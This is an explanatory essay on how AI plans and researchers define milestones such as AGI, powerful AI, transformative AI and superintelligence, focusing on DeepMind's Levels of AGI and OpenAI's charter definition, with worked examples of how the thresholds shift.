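# What AI plans mean by AGI, powerful AI, superhuman coder and superintelligence, and how these milestones rank

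## What a definition of an AI milestone has to specify

An AI milestone is a named level of AI capability that a plan, forecast or demand depends on. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the best known. Others include superintelligence, "powerful AI", the "superhuman coder" and the "automated AI researcher". AI companies use milestones as targets, forecasters estimate when they will be reached, and campaigners want governments to prohibit at least one. Nobody has the authority to set the names' meanings, so each means what its author wrote down, and the name alone does not show which milestone is harder to reach.

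Dates for AI milestones are hard to compare when the milestones are defined differently. In *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how its own staff use AI, OpenAI reported strong progress toward its goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, meaning a system that does research on AI under human supervision. When Anthropic sent policy advice to the White House in March 2025, it announced that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. In the advice itself, Anthropic (2025) wrote only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It defines powerful AI as a system that matches Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, works on its own for days or weeks, and operates laboratory equipment. Anthropic's date is earlier even though its milestone requires broader abilities. Also, OpenAI's date is a target for its own work, while Anthropic's is an expectation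 about AI in general.

### Five questions

To compare definitions like these, it helps to put the same questions to all of them:

1. Which tasks must the AI do: coding, AI research, any job a person can do remotely, all cognitive work, or physical work too?
2. Which humans must it match or beat: the median worker, the top expert, or everyone?
3. How much must it do without help, and on tasks of what length?
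4. How fast must it run, in how many copies, and at what cost?
5. Does the definition measure what the AI can do, or what it does to the world?

One possible milestone is an AI that writes software as well as the median engineer at an AI company, on tasks that take the engineer a day, at the engineer's speed and for the engineer's salary. Changing any one of these conditions moves the milestone.

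A milestone becomes much harder to reach if its tasks widen from coding to AI R&D, the research and engineering that makes AI systems better, because code is only part of that work. OpenAI sorts its researchers' use of AI with a scheme from the research group Epoch AI, which has six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running the training and the tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. A superb coder might be useless at deciding what to work on, which takes research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. OpenAI found that, as of September 2026, high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what its coding agents wrote, and people still judged which ideas and results to pursue. Widening the tasks to everything a person can do through a computer adds work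 such as law, finance and writing novels. Including physical work adds a need for robots, since an AI could meet every cognitive standard and still be unable to rewire a house.

A definition of an AI milestone has to specify whom the AI is compared with. For coding, that could be the median engineer or the best one alive. Some definitions express this choice as a human percentile, where an AI at the 90th percentile does the task better than 90% of a comparison group. The group matters as much as the number. Most adults cannot program, so an AI that beats 90% of all adults at programming may be a mediocre programmer, while one that beats 90% of professional engineers is very good. If an AI must equal the top expert in every field, no single person can serve as the comparison, because the best chemist and the best novelist are different people. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter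 of the essay *Keep the Future Human*, which argues against building either, makes this point about one common reading of AGI, which in effect compares the AI with a large collection of top experts combined.

Autonomy and task length are separate requirements, though they are easy to confuse. An AI may complete a long task only because a person corrected it along the way. At OpenAI, over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Building an AI that can complete a day-long coding task is easier if an engineer may intervene partway through, and harder if the task is lengthened to a month.

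The usual measure of task length is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR timed people with the relevant expertise on a set of tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and estimated the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. A one-day horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are for people. It does not mean that the AI can run unattended for a day, a common misreading that METR rejects in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and the AI might need only minutes. The people METR timed also had little context for each task, so someone who did the same work every day would probably be quicker.

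Succeeding half the time is a low standard for an employee, but a higher standard is hard to test. METR (2026) estimated that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% had faults that made them impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero. METR was also wary of drawing strong conclusions from horizons of months or years, because its test tasks are self-contained, whereas most human work on that scale involves other people.

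Some definitions of AGI include task length. One is the "t-AGI" scheme proposed by the researcher Richard Ngo. As the introductory site AISafety.info explains it, a "1-second AGI" can do most tasks that take a person one second, and a "1-month AGI" can do things like develop new apps and review scientific papers. Under this scheme, AGI is a long series of milestones rather than a single one.

Speed, number of copies and cost get less attention than they should. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* (2023), a survey of the field's vocabulary from the Institute for Law & AI, includes a definition of human-level AI that can be read in two ways. On one reading, the AI can reproduce what a human does "at any cost and speed". On the other, it can replace a human, which means that it is as cheap and works in the same situations. An AI that can do day-long coding tasks but costs a million dollars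 a day meets the first definition but is too expensive to meet the second. A definition can also require much more than human speed. Powerful AI, as defined by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, runs in millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies at ten times human speed could do as much in a day as ten million people, provided the work can be divided among them. Much research can't be divided this way because one experiment has to wait for the results of another, so extra speed helps but extra copies don't.

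### Ability and effect

A definition also has to specify whether it measures an AI's ability or its effect, because this changes what evidence would show that the milestone has been reached. Tests can show that an AI codes as well as the median engineer. A definition could instead require that AI has halved the number of engineers at AI companies. An AI that codes that well might exist for years without this happening if managers didn't trust it, or a weaker tool might cause it. A capability milestone and an effect milestone can therefore come in either order, and reaching one doesn't necessarily mean reaching the other.

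Transformative AI is the standard example of an effect definition. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that needed to say which AI developments it cared about. In its short form, transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky thought this left too much to judgment and added a longer version, which any one of three things would satisfy:

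- AI that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that becomes the main driver of such a transition;
- AI that could do, unaided and at about the cost of human labour, the tasks behind most of the full-time jobs of 2016 or over half of world wages;
- some technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of such a transition itself.

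The item about jobs is really a capability definition, and a fairly careful one, because it specifies the tasks, the autonomy, the cost and a date. The date matters because people move to new work as machines take over the old, so a definition based on whatever jobs exist at the time would keep changing. Karnofsky conceded that neither his shorter nor his longer definition strictly implies the other, though he thought AI that met the longer one would quite likely meet the shorter. He also meant transformative AI to be a mostly less restrictive term than AGI or superintelligence. For example, an AI that was excellent at generating and testing scientific hypotheses but poor at much else could qualify.

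A definition also has to specify how large a change counts. Three years later Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the phrase took it to mean something much too small. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than the change around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war. This comparison establishes the order of magnitude but does not provide a test. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which compares several definitions of the term, notes that even with examples of the advances in question, it is far from obvious what it would mean for them to cause change on that scale.

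A stronger objection is that effect definitions do not describe AI systems at all. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", describes the state of the world. Whether an AI outperforms a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether society lets AI run large experiments on people. They argue that society should not and will not allow this, so no laboratory test of the AI could settle the question. They think people could recognise AGI only in retrospect, after decades of slow adoption. They also criticise capability definitions, which in practice rely on benchmark scores that developers can raise without making anything useful.

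Google DeepMind's researchers define AGI by ability. One of their six principles, as summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, is to focus on potential and not on deployment. That seems right for anyone who wants warning before the effects arrive. It doesn't resolve the complaint about benchmarks, which is strongest for the broadest milestones because no test could cover all the tasks. A milestone limited to coding or AI research is easier to test, since an AI company can try the system on its own staff's work. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want early warning of AI that improves itself, but they object that definitions of AGI fail to capture it. Milestones for AI coders and AI researchers come closer to capturing it.

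### How widely usage varies

LawAI counted 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI and sorted them into four groups by whether they describe the AI's form, the technical route to it, its effects on society, or particular dangerous capabilities. About twenty of the definitions based on form are for AGI. One of them distinguishes a weak sense, in which AI performs satisfactorily on a broad range of tasks, from a strong sense, in which it can do every task a person can. These are separate milestones, probably years apart. Definitions of superintelligence range from AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains to AI that might be as far above people as people are above insects.

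Experts disagree about how to classify these definitions. LawAI puts OpenAI's 2018 sentence in the group for effects on society. METR's memo *AGI* quotes it alongside definitions by capability, before turning to definitions by economic effect. Its examples of the latter are $100 billion in profits, which according to press reports was Microsoft and OpenAI's financial definition of AGI, and world economic growth of 10% a year. Both classifications are defensible, because "outperform" sounds like something one could test and "economically valuable" brings in the whole economy.

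METR's memo also traces one early definition of AGI to a 1997 paper on international security by Mark Gubrud, who described AI that rivals the human brain in complexity and speed and is usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. METR itself defines AGI as AI that "automates the vast majority of non-physical work" to the standard of an expert, and it counts complex projects that take several months as part of that work. This is one of the clearer definitions, but it still leaves gaps when checked against the five questions. It specifies the tasks (nearly all non-physical work), the comparison group (experts) and the length of the work (months), but not the speed, number of copies or cost. "Automates" could also mean either that the AI can do the work or that it is already doing it. METR probably means the former, because it treats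 the rate of adoption as a separate uncertainty.

AI companies still use their own terms in their plans, although others have tried to end the confusion by agreeing on a single measure. In 2025 a large group that included Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus proposed a quantified definition of AGI on the grounds that the term had become a "constantly moving goalpost", according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *New AGI Definition and Senate Bill Would Establish Liability for AI Harms*.

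### What depends on each milestone

AI plans use milestones for different purposes. OpenAI has made the automated AI researcher a company target and will judge for itself whether it has met it. Its charter commits it to developing AGI for everyone's benefit. Google DeepMind's researchers offer their levels of AGI as a common scale for comparing models and assessing risks. The scenario *AI 2027* uses the superhuman coder and its successors as stages of a forecast, in which the date of each later stage depends on how much the AI of the previous stage speeds up research. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei called powerful AI the level that raises civilizational worries for him. Other proposals would cap AI at a stated level for everyone. Campaigners who want a ban on superintelligence need a definition that marks where lawful development ends.

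A loose definition does little harm in a company target, but it could make a ban unworkable. Developers have to be able to tell beforehand whether a ban would cover a planned system, and the definition has to keep covering the right systems as technology changes. LawAI gives two cases where a definition failed to do this. The Outer Space Treaty prohibited placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", and the Soviet Union developed a system that could put nuclear weapons into space without technically completing an orbit. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", which it defined by a fixed number of operations per second. Because ordinary computers kept getting faster, officials had to revise the number six times within a decade.

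## Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

The best-known published scale for AI milestones comes from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) proposed a series of levels, modelled on the car industry's numbered levels of driving automation, rather than a single threshold for AGI. They first posted the paper in 2023 and last revised it in September 2025. The scale has two dimensions: performance, or depth, is how well an AI does a task compared with people, and generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks it can do at that level. These correspond to the questions of which humans an AI must match and which tasks it must do, so the scale is a useful reference even for milestones defined without mentioning it.

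### The grid

Each performance level has a narrow version, which covers a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and a general version, which covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The examples come from the paper and mostly date from 2023.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
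| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant | Not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly; the image generator DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | Not yet achieved |
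| 5: Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold; the chess program Stockfish | Not yet achieved |

AlphaFold shows why the grid needs both dimensions. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure better than the world's top scientists can, which puts it at Level 5, but it does nothing else, so it is narrow. "Levels of AGI" calls a general system at Level 5 artificial superintelligence (ASI). Such a system might also do things that no human can, such as communicating with animals. Any success at those tasks counts as superhuman because no human can do them.

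A general system is rated at the highest level it meets or exceeds on most tasks. A Competent AGI must therefore be at or above the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, though it may be far better at some of them. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, which made them Emerging AGI overall. The 2025 revision kept the 2023 ratings, so they don't describe later systems.

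*Levels of AGI* suggests that Competent AGI best matches most earlier ideas of AGI, and that reaching it may set off rapid social change. The paper places OpenAI's 2018 definition two levels higher, at Exceptional.

Percentiles rank the levels but don't show how far apart they are. Going from the 99th percentile to beating everyone might be a small step in proofreading, but in a field like mathematics, where the best people are far better than the very good, it could be harder than all the earlier steps together.

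### Six principles

Before building the grid, Morris and colleagues compared nine earlier definitions of AGI and related ideas, starting with the Turing test, and drew six principles from them:

1. Define AGI by what a system can do, whatever process produces the result.
2. Require both generality and performance.
3. Require cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but not physical ones. Metacognitive tasks include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.
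4. Judge a system's potential and ignore whether anyone has deployed it.
5. Test it on realistic tasks that people value, including socially and artistically, which the authors call ecological validity.
6. Describe the path to AGI instead of a single endpoint.

The principles on capabilities, physical tasks and deployment are the most useful for comparing milestones, because each removes a requirement that would otherwise confuse the comparison. Under the capabilities principle, an AI doesn't have to be conscious or think as people do. The grid leaves out physical tasks, so an AGI could fail a test that came with one of the nine earlier definitions, working as a cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. If a milestone requires physical work, the grid doesn't measure that part of it.

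Under the deployment principle, every level is a capability milestone, unlike transformative AI. "Levels of AGI" adopts this principle to keep legal, social and ethical obstacles to deployment out of a technical rating.

The principle of rating a system's potential rather than its deployment does not fit easily with the one about realistic tasks. "Levels of AGI" rated DALL-E 2 as Expert, but noted that many users got only Competent results because writing good prompts was hard enough that people bought and sold them. DALL-E 2 therefore rates higher on potential than on ordinary use. The paper says tests should approximate performance in use, which seems sensible but brings some of the obstacles to deployment back into the score.

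### Why autonomy has its own scale

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately, on six levels that describe how people and AI divide the work. For each level, they predict which kind of AI would likely make it practical.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | AI likely to make it practical |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A human does everything | None |
| 1: Tool | A human controls the task and automates mundane parts of it | Competent narrow AI |
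| 2: Consultant | The AI has a substantive role, but only when a human calls on it | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | Human and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads; a human gives guidance and feedback or does parts of the task | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Exceptional AGI or ASI |

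The performance score excludes autonomy because people choose how much autonomy to give a system. Greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but a company can still choose, perhaps for good reasons, to use a very capable model as a consultant. "Levels of AGI" compares this to driving, where people will still want ordinary cars after fully self-driving ones are common, whether for teaching learners, for pleasure, or for conditions in which sensors fail. If autonomy counted toward the AGI level, a company could lower its system's level just by requiring a manager to approve each action. Separate scales also help in assessing risk, because an Exceptional AGI that only answers questions poses different risks from one that acts by itself.

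*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which scores competing definitions of AGI on how well they could settle a dispute, gives the framework a high mark for stating what role autonomy plays. But several AI plans define their milestones partly by how long an AI can work without help, and neither of DeepMind's scales includes task length. If a system were at the 99th percentile on hour-long tasks and the 20th on month-long projects, its level would depend on how many of each were in the test. The performance score does cover part of what autonomy requires, because the metacognitive tasks include knowing when to ask for help.

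### Rating an uneven system

Suppose an AI performs at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on 60% of cognitive tasks and at the 40th percentile on the rest. Its level depends on what "most tasks" means. If it means more than half, the strong 60% are enough and the system is an Exceptional AGI. If it means 90%, some of the weak tasks have to count too, and the 40th percentile is below Competent, so the system is an Emerging AGI, three levels lower. It can't be rated Competent or Expert under any threshold.

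Morris and colleagues do not set the threshold. They expect it to be a very high percentage but probably not 100%, since people also have uneven abilities and still count as generally intelligent. By that standard, the system is an Emerging AGI, the same level as the ChatGPT of 2023, even though it outperforms 99% of skilled people at more than half of all tasks. They also leave open whether some tasks should be compulsory. If learning new skills were compulsory and the system were weak at it, the system could miss the higher level even under the lenient reading.

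A fixed percentage would also require a rule for what counts as one task. If a system did well on six of ten tasks, and all six were kinds of programming, it would be strong on 60% of the test. A tester who counted those six as one task would have five tasks in total, and the same system would be strong on 20% of them.

The level also depends on who counts as a skilled adult. The paper defines the comparison group as adults who possess the relevant skill, so it matters how much skill a person needs to be included. Take one of the system's weak tasks, such as translating contracts, and suppose that 1,000 people do it professionally. The system beats 400 of them, which puts it at the 40th percentile. Now add 1,000 people who trained as translators but never practised, and suppose that the system beats them all. It beats 1,400 people out of 2,000 and moves up to the 70th percentile. If the group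 were all adults, and only 1% of them could translate contracts at all, the system would beat about 99.4%. Assuming that every weak task works the same way, the possible ratings are:

| Comparison group for the weak tasks | "Most" means over half | "Most" means 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Practising professionals | Exceptional | Emerging |
| Everyone trained in the skill | Exceptional | Competent |
| All adults | Exceptional | Exceptional |

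The paper's wording rules out comparing an AI with all adults, but its one example still uses a broad group. It says an AI's English writing should be compared with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English, a far larger group than professional writers. The paper also rates DALL-E 2 as Expert because its images are better than most people can draw, which is a comparison with people in general rather than with illustrators. On this broad reading, a Competent AGI could be worse than the median professional at most jobs, which matters for any plan that expects AGI to replace workers.

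Uneven ability is common enough in AI to have a name, jaggedness, and DeepMind researchers have since proposed a way to measure it. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, start with the AI's score on each task, subtract the human average, and divide by the human standard deviation:

z = (AI score − human average) / human standard deviation

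They cap each z at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so one vastly superhuman result can't outweigh the others. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the capped values across all tasks. An index of zero means the AI is equally far above or below people on every task.

In a demonstration with two tasks, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 on competition mathematics and −1.02 on visual puzzles, for an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was better at both and more even, scoring 2.29 and 0.47 for an index of 0.91. Two tasks can only illustrate the method, and the comparison groups differed, with expert humans as the baseline for mathematics.

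If human scores follow a normal distribution, the 60/40 system has an average z of about 1.29 and an index of about 1.26. An AI at the 90th percentile on every task would have almost the same average but an index of zero, and it would be an Expert AGI under any reading of "most". An average score therefore can't establish a level. Evaluations also need to report the spread, and preferably the whole profile of strengths and weaknesses.

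### Which level DeepMind means by AGI

DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), is written for Level 4, or Exceptional AGI, which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The plan sets out how the company intends to prevent AI from severely harming humanity, focusing on harm from people misusing AI and from AI knowingly acting against its developer's intent. Shah, Irpan and colleagues introduced the name "Exceptional" because they thought it described the level better than "Virtuoso", and the 2025 revision of the framework adopted it.

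Shah and colleagues chose Level 4 partly for illustration. Different capabilities enable different harms, so they did not think that all the dangers would appear at one point on the scale. Level 4 is still a natural choice, because "Levels of AGI" expected many concerns about extreme risks to emerge at the Exceptional and Superhuman levels.

The plan leaves the novel risks of superintelligence to future work. The justification is approximate continuity, the assumption that AI will not make large, sudden jumps in general ability as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. Developers can then prepare for the next few steps and put off the rest. But the assumption doesn't limit how fast AI progresses in calendar time. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that AI will automate research, including research on AI, and leave people very little time to react. If so, Level 5 could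 follow soon after Level 4, and developers would soon need the work they had postponed.

A later DeepMind paper, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets AGI much lower, at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. It cites Competent AGI, Level 2, as the equivalent. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, co-wrote this paper, the safety plan and the original framework. A DeepMind statement about when AGI will arrive is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies a level.

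Genewein and colleagues also set a higher standard for superintelligence than Level 5 does. Level 5 requires an AI to outperform every individual human, while their ASI must outperform large groups of experts at virtually everything people do. As a rough guide, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. ASI would reliably outperform them in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. They limit the experts to 2010 technology because better tools make people more capable, which would keep raising the standard. Without that limit, in the extreme case, humans could match ASI at any task by building an ASI and letting it do the work.

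These definitions of AGI and ASI leave a wide gap between them. Genewein and colleagues say that an AI that equalled human experts across a broad set of tasks, without surpassing them at any, would arguably be a form of superintelligence too. They draw no finer distinctions because they see intelligence as a continuum. They model it on the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure that averages an agent's performance over every task a computer could pose, with more weight on simpler tasks. If AGI and ASI are far enough apart on such a scale, the exact thresholds matter little for a discussion of how AI might get from one to the other, though they matter more to a government or company that has promised to act when a threshold is crossed.

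### The 2026 framework of ten faculties

DeepMind has also proposed a way to supply the tests that the Levels of AGI lack. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

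To test an AI, evaluators first give it a broad set of tasks for each faculty, using private questions that it can't have seen in training. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large sample of people. Finally, they work out what percentage of the sample the AI outperforms on each faculty. The result is a cognitive profile with ten entries instead of one overall level.

Burnell and colleagues describe a few profiles an AI could have across ten faculties. An AI that scores below the human median on any faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real work. An AI above the median on all ten matches at least half the human sample on each, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. They do not call any of these profiles AGI, though they say that an AI lagging behind humans on even one faculty can't match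 the generality of human intelligence.

This partly settles what "most tasks" means, because all ten faculties count. But each faculty's score still combines many tasks, so a strong result on one task can hide a weak result on another. The 60/40 system would show serious weaknesses if its weak tasks all belonged to four faculties, but it might score above the median on every faculty if they were spread evenly over the ten.

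Burnell and colleagues also propose a different comparison group, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (roughly a high-school diploma). Using a single sample avoids the argument about who counts as skilled, but it sets a low standard for specialist work because few people in it would know any surgery or contract law. An AI could beat the sample's median on all ten faculties and still fall short of Competent AGI, which requires it to match people who have the relevant skills. An AI might also do most skilled tasks competently but score below the median on attention.

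The framework is not yet a working test. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good benchmarks are also public, so models may have trained on the answers. To help fill the gaps, DeepMind ran a contest from March 17 to April 16, 2026, with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of those four faculties and of executive functions (Burnell and Kelly, 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI*).

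The main rival to DeepMind's framework is *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by a group that included Hendrycks, Bengio and Marcus. It defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores AI systems from 0% to 100%, where 100% is AGI. Like DeepMind's framework, it borrows from psychology. Such approaches are weak in one respect, as DeepMind's researchers acknowledge, because nobody has yet shown that an AI's scores on cognitive faculties predict how well it does real work. Burnell and colleagues want companies to test AI on the actual job before deploying it.

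### Objections to the scale

The most practical objection to the Levels of AGI is that they come with no agreed set of tests. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* gives the framework only partial credit for this, because it lists requirements for future benchmarks but doesn't supply a runnable one. Morris and colleagues deliberately left out a benchmark because they thought developing one was too complex for a single group and needed views from many organisations and disciplines. They also argued that nobody can list everything a general intelligence could do, so they proposed a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks.

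This is a reasonable defence of a research framework, but it limits what the scale can do in a plan. The scale works better for showing that an AI has not reached a level, which takes only some tasks that people can typically do and the AI can't, than for confirming that it has, which requires the whole benchmark. A living benchmark also lets testers add harder tasks whenever an AI is about to pass. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that there is no established procedure for changing the levels or the tests.

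A related criticism is that percentiles are hard to define or measure for many tasks. Some tasks, such as writing a good novel, have no agreed score. Others require skills that very few people have. Even when many people have the skill, measuring high percentiles requires large samples, because a sample of 100 skilled people will include only about one above the 99th percentile.

Level 5 is even harder to verify, because testing a sample of people can't show that an AI beats all humans. Burnell and colleagues faced this problem in their own framework, and preferred the 99th percentile to the sample's maximum because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. Most work also has no equivalent of a world chess champion to test an AI against.

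Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, object to the way researchers choose the humans. Many comparisons use whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students or online workers, so "human level" depends on the sample and on the benchmark. They would replace percentiles with a scale based on the share of the world's population that could do a task:

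level = −log_B(share of people who succeed)

If the base B is 10, a task that one person in ten can do is at level 1, and a task that one in a thousand can do is at level 3. This scale separates the hardest tasks more clearly than percentiles do, since a task that one person in a thousand can do and a task that one in a million can do would both be above the 99th percentile.

The method has its own problems. Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues had a language model estimate the world's success rate from the results of narrower groups, such as school pupils. Few people may also be able to do a task because few have studied it, so a low success rate is weak evidence that the task is hard. This may partly explain why the researchers found that AI systems rank higher against humans in knowledge than in other abilities.

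DeepMind's researchers have partial answers to the problems with percentiles. Restricting the comparison to skilled adults avoids crediting an AI for beating people who never learned the task. For tasks no human can do, the original framework counts success as superhuman, and the jaggedness paper caps the score. It is less settled whether the humans may use tools, including AI tools. Morris and colleagues thought this should depend on the task. They would compare a self-driving car, for example, with a driver who has modern safety aids. Burnell and colleagues ask for at least the same tools on both sides.

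The levels do not account for speed, number of copies or cost, which is their most serious omission for ranking milestones. One of the nine definitions that Morris and colleagues reviewed, Gubrud's from 1997, requires AI to rival the human brain in speed, but none of their six principles mentions speed. Two systems could therefore both be Exceptional AGI even if one runs as a single copy at human speed and the other as a million copies at fifty times that speed.

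DeepMind researchers recognise in later papers that speed matters. Burnell and colleagues call response speed a key measure and want evaluators to record it for every faculty, but separately, because it depends partly on hardware and networks. Shah and colleagues go further in a footnote, saying that automating current human abilities and running them at much larger scale and speed could produce results "qualitatively beyond what humans accomplish". If so, enough fast Level 4 systems might do much of what people fear from superintelligence, even if none reached Level 5.

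## AGI in the OpenAI charter

OpenAI's definition of AGI is among the most widely quoted, and for years a multibillion-dollar contract depended on the term. The definition comes from OpenAI's April 2018 charter, which gave the company's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind's researchers placed this definition at Exceptional, the fourth of their five levels, but its wording also allows readings well below that level and some way above it.

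### Phrase by phrase

"Highly autonomous" doesn't specify how long a task the AI must handle or how much human help it can have. When OpenAI co-founders Brockman and Sutskever restated the definition in *The OpenAI Mission* (2019), they wrote only "automated systems", and described a computer that works "with minimal human input". Minimal input could mean one instruction at the start of a year-long project or an approval every hour. Still, requiring autonomy at all makes the charter stricter in one respect than DeepMind's performance scale, which leaves it out. A highly capable AI that could only answer questions might be an Exceptional AGI on DeepMind's scale, but it would hardly be an AGI in OpenAI's sense.

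The definition also leaves unclear whether one AI has to do everything. A translation program, a coding agent and a diagnostic tool might together outperform people at a great deal of work, although none of them is general. The plural "systems" seems to allow such a group to count as AGI, while the word "general" in AGI counts against it. OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft, made public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, uses the singular, "a highly autonomous system", according to The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). Even the singular doesn't settle much, because a developer can connect several specialised models behind one interface and call the result a system. Brockman and Sutskever pictured AGI both as one computer system and as something like "a hyper-effective company".

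The charter doesn't specify which humans AGI must "outperform". The natural comparison is with people who do the work for a living, but that could mean the average accountant or the best one. The charter doesn't define performance either. An AI that drafts slightly worse contracts than a lawyer, but in a minute and for a dollar, outperforms the lawyer on speed and price but not on quality, and some clients would prefer it.

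The word "outperform" also leaves unclear whether the definition measures ability or effect, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor could read the sentence as a description of the world. In a court filing in April 2025, OpenAI described AGI as AI "with the ability to outperform humans". That wording makes clear that the measure is ability, but it drops both "most" and "economically valuable work". The company has also defined AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", on the web page *Our vision for the future of AGI* and in the post *Planning for AGI and beyond*. This definition doesn't mention work, and an AI could meet it while being too unreliable to employ.

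"Most" could refer to tasks, jobs or wages. Counting tasks and counting jobs can give different results because a job combines many tasks. An AI that beat people at 90% of the tasks in every job would not cover any whole job. Counting by wages gives an hour of surgery more weight than an hour of cleaning.

"Economically valuable work" literally includes plumbing and nursing, but many people who use the definition have only computer work in mind. The phrase also isn't tied to the work of a particular year, unlike Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, which refers to the jobs of 2016.

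### What physical work does to the count

Some invented figures show how much these choices matter. Suppose that an economy has 100 workers who all work the same hours:

- 40 have desk jobs, which pay $90,000 and involve no physical work;
- 30 have mixed jobs such as nursing, which pay $60,000 and are half physical;
- 30 have manual jobs, which pay $40,000 and are 80% physical.

Suppose there are two AIs without robot bodies, one that outperforms people at all non-physical work and another that outperforms them at 70% of the non-physical hours in every job.

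| Way of counting "most" | AI better at all non-physical work | AI better at 70% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of non-physical work only | 100% | 70% |
| Hours of all work | 61% | 43% |
| Wages for those hours | 72% | 50.3% |
| Whole jobs | 40% | 0% |
| Wages of whole jobs | 55% | 0% |

The more capable AI covers most work by every measure except the count of whole jobs. The less capable AI easily covers most work if physical work is excluded. If physical work is included, it doesn't cover most work measured by hours, but it narrowly does measured by wages, because desk work pays better.

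More generally, if physical work makes up a share p of all hours, an AI without robots has to outperform people in more than 0.5 / (1 − p) of the non-physical hours to qualify. In this economy p is 39%, so the threshold is about 82%. If p were half or more, no AI could qualify without robots.

### A weak reading and a strong one

On a weak reading, which takes the easier option for each phrase of the charter's definition, AGI is a collection of AI systems that, with occasional human checks, outperform the average worker in the field at over half the hours of paid non-physical work. This doesn't require robots, a single general model or the ability to match top experts. Employers might still need a person in almost every job. These systems would rank around Competent or lower on DeepMind's scale, because DeepMind's researchers expect "most tasks" to mean a very high percentage, while "most"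 here means anything over 50%.

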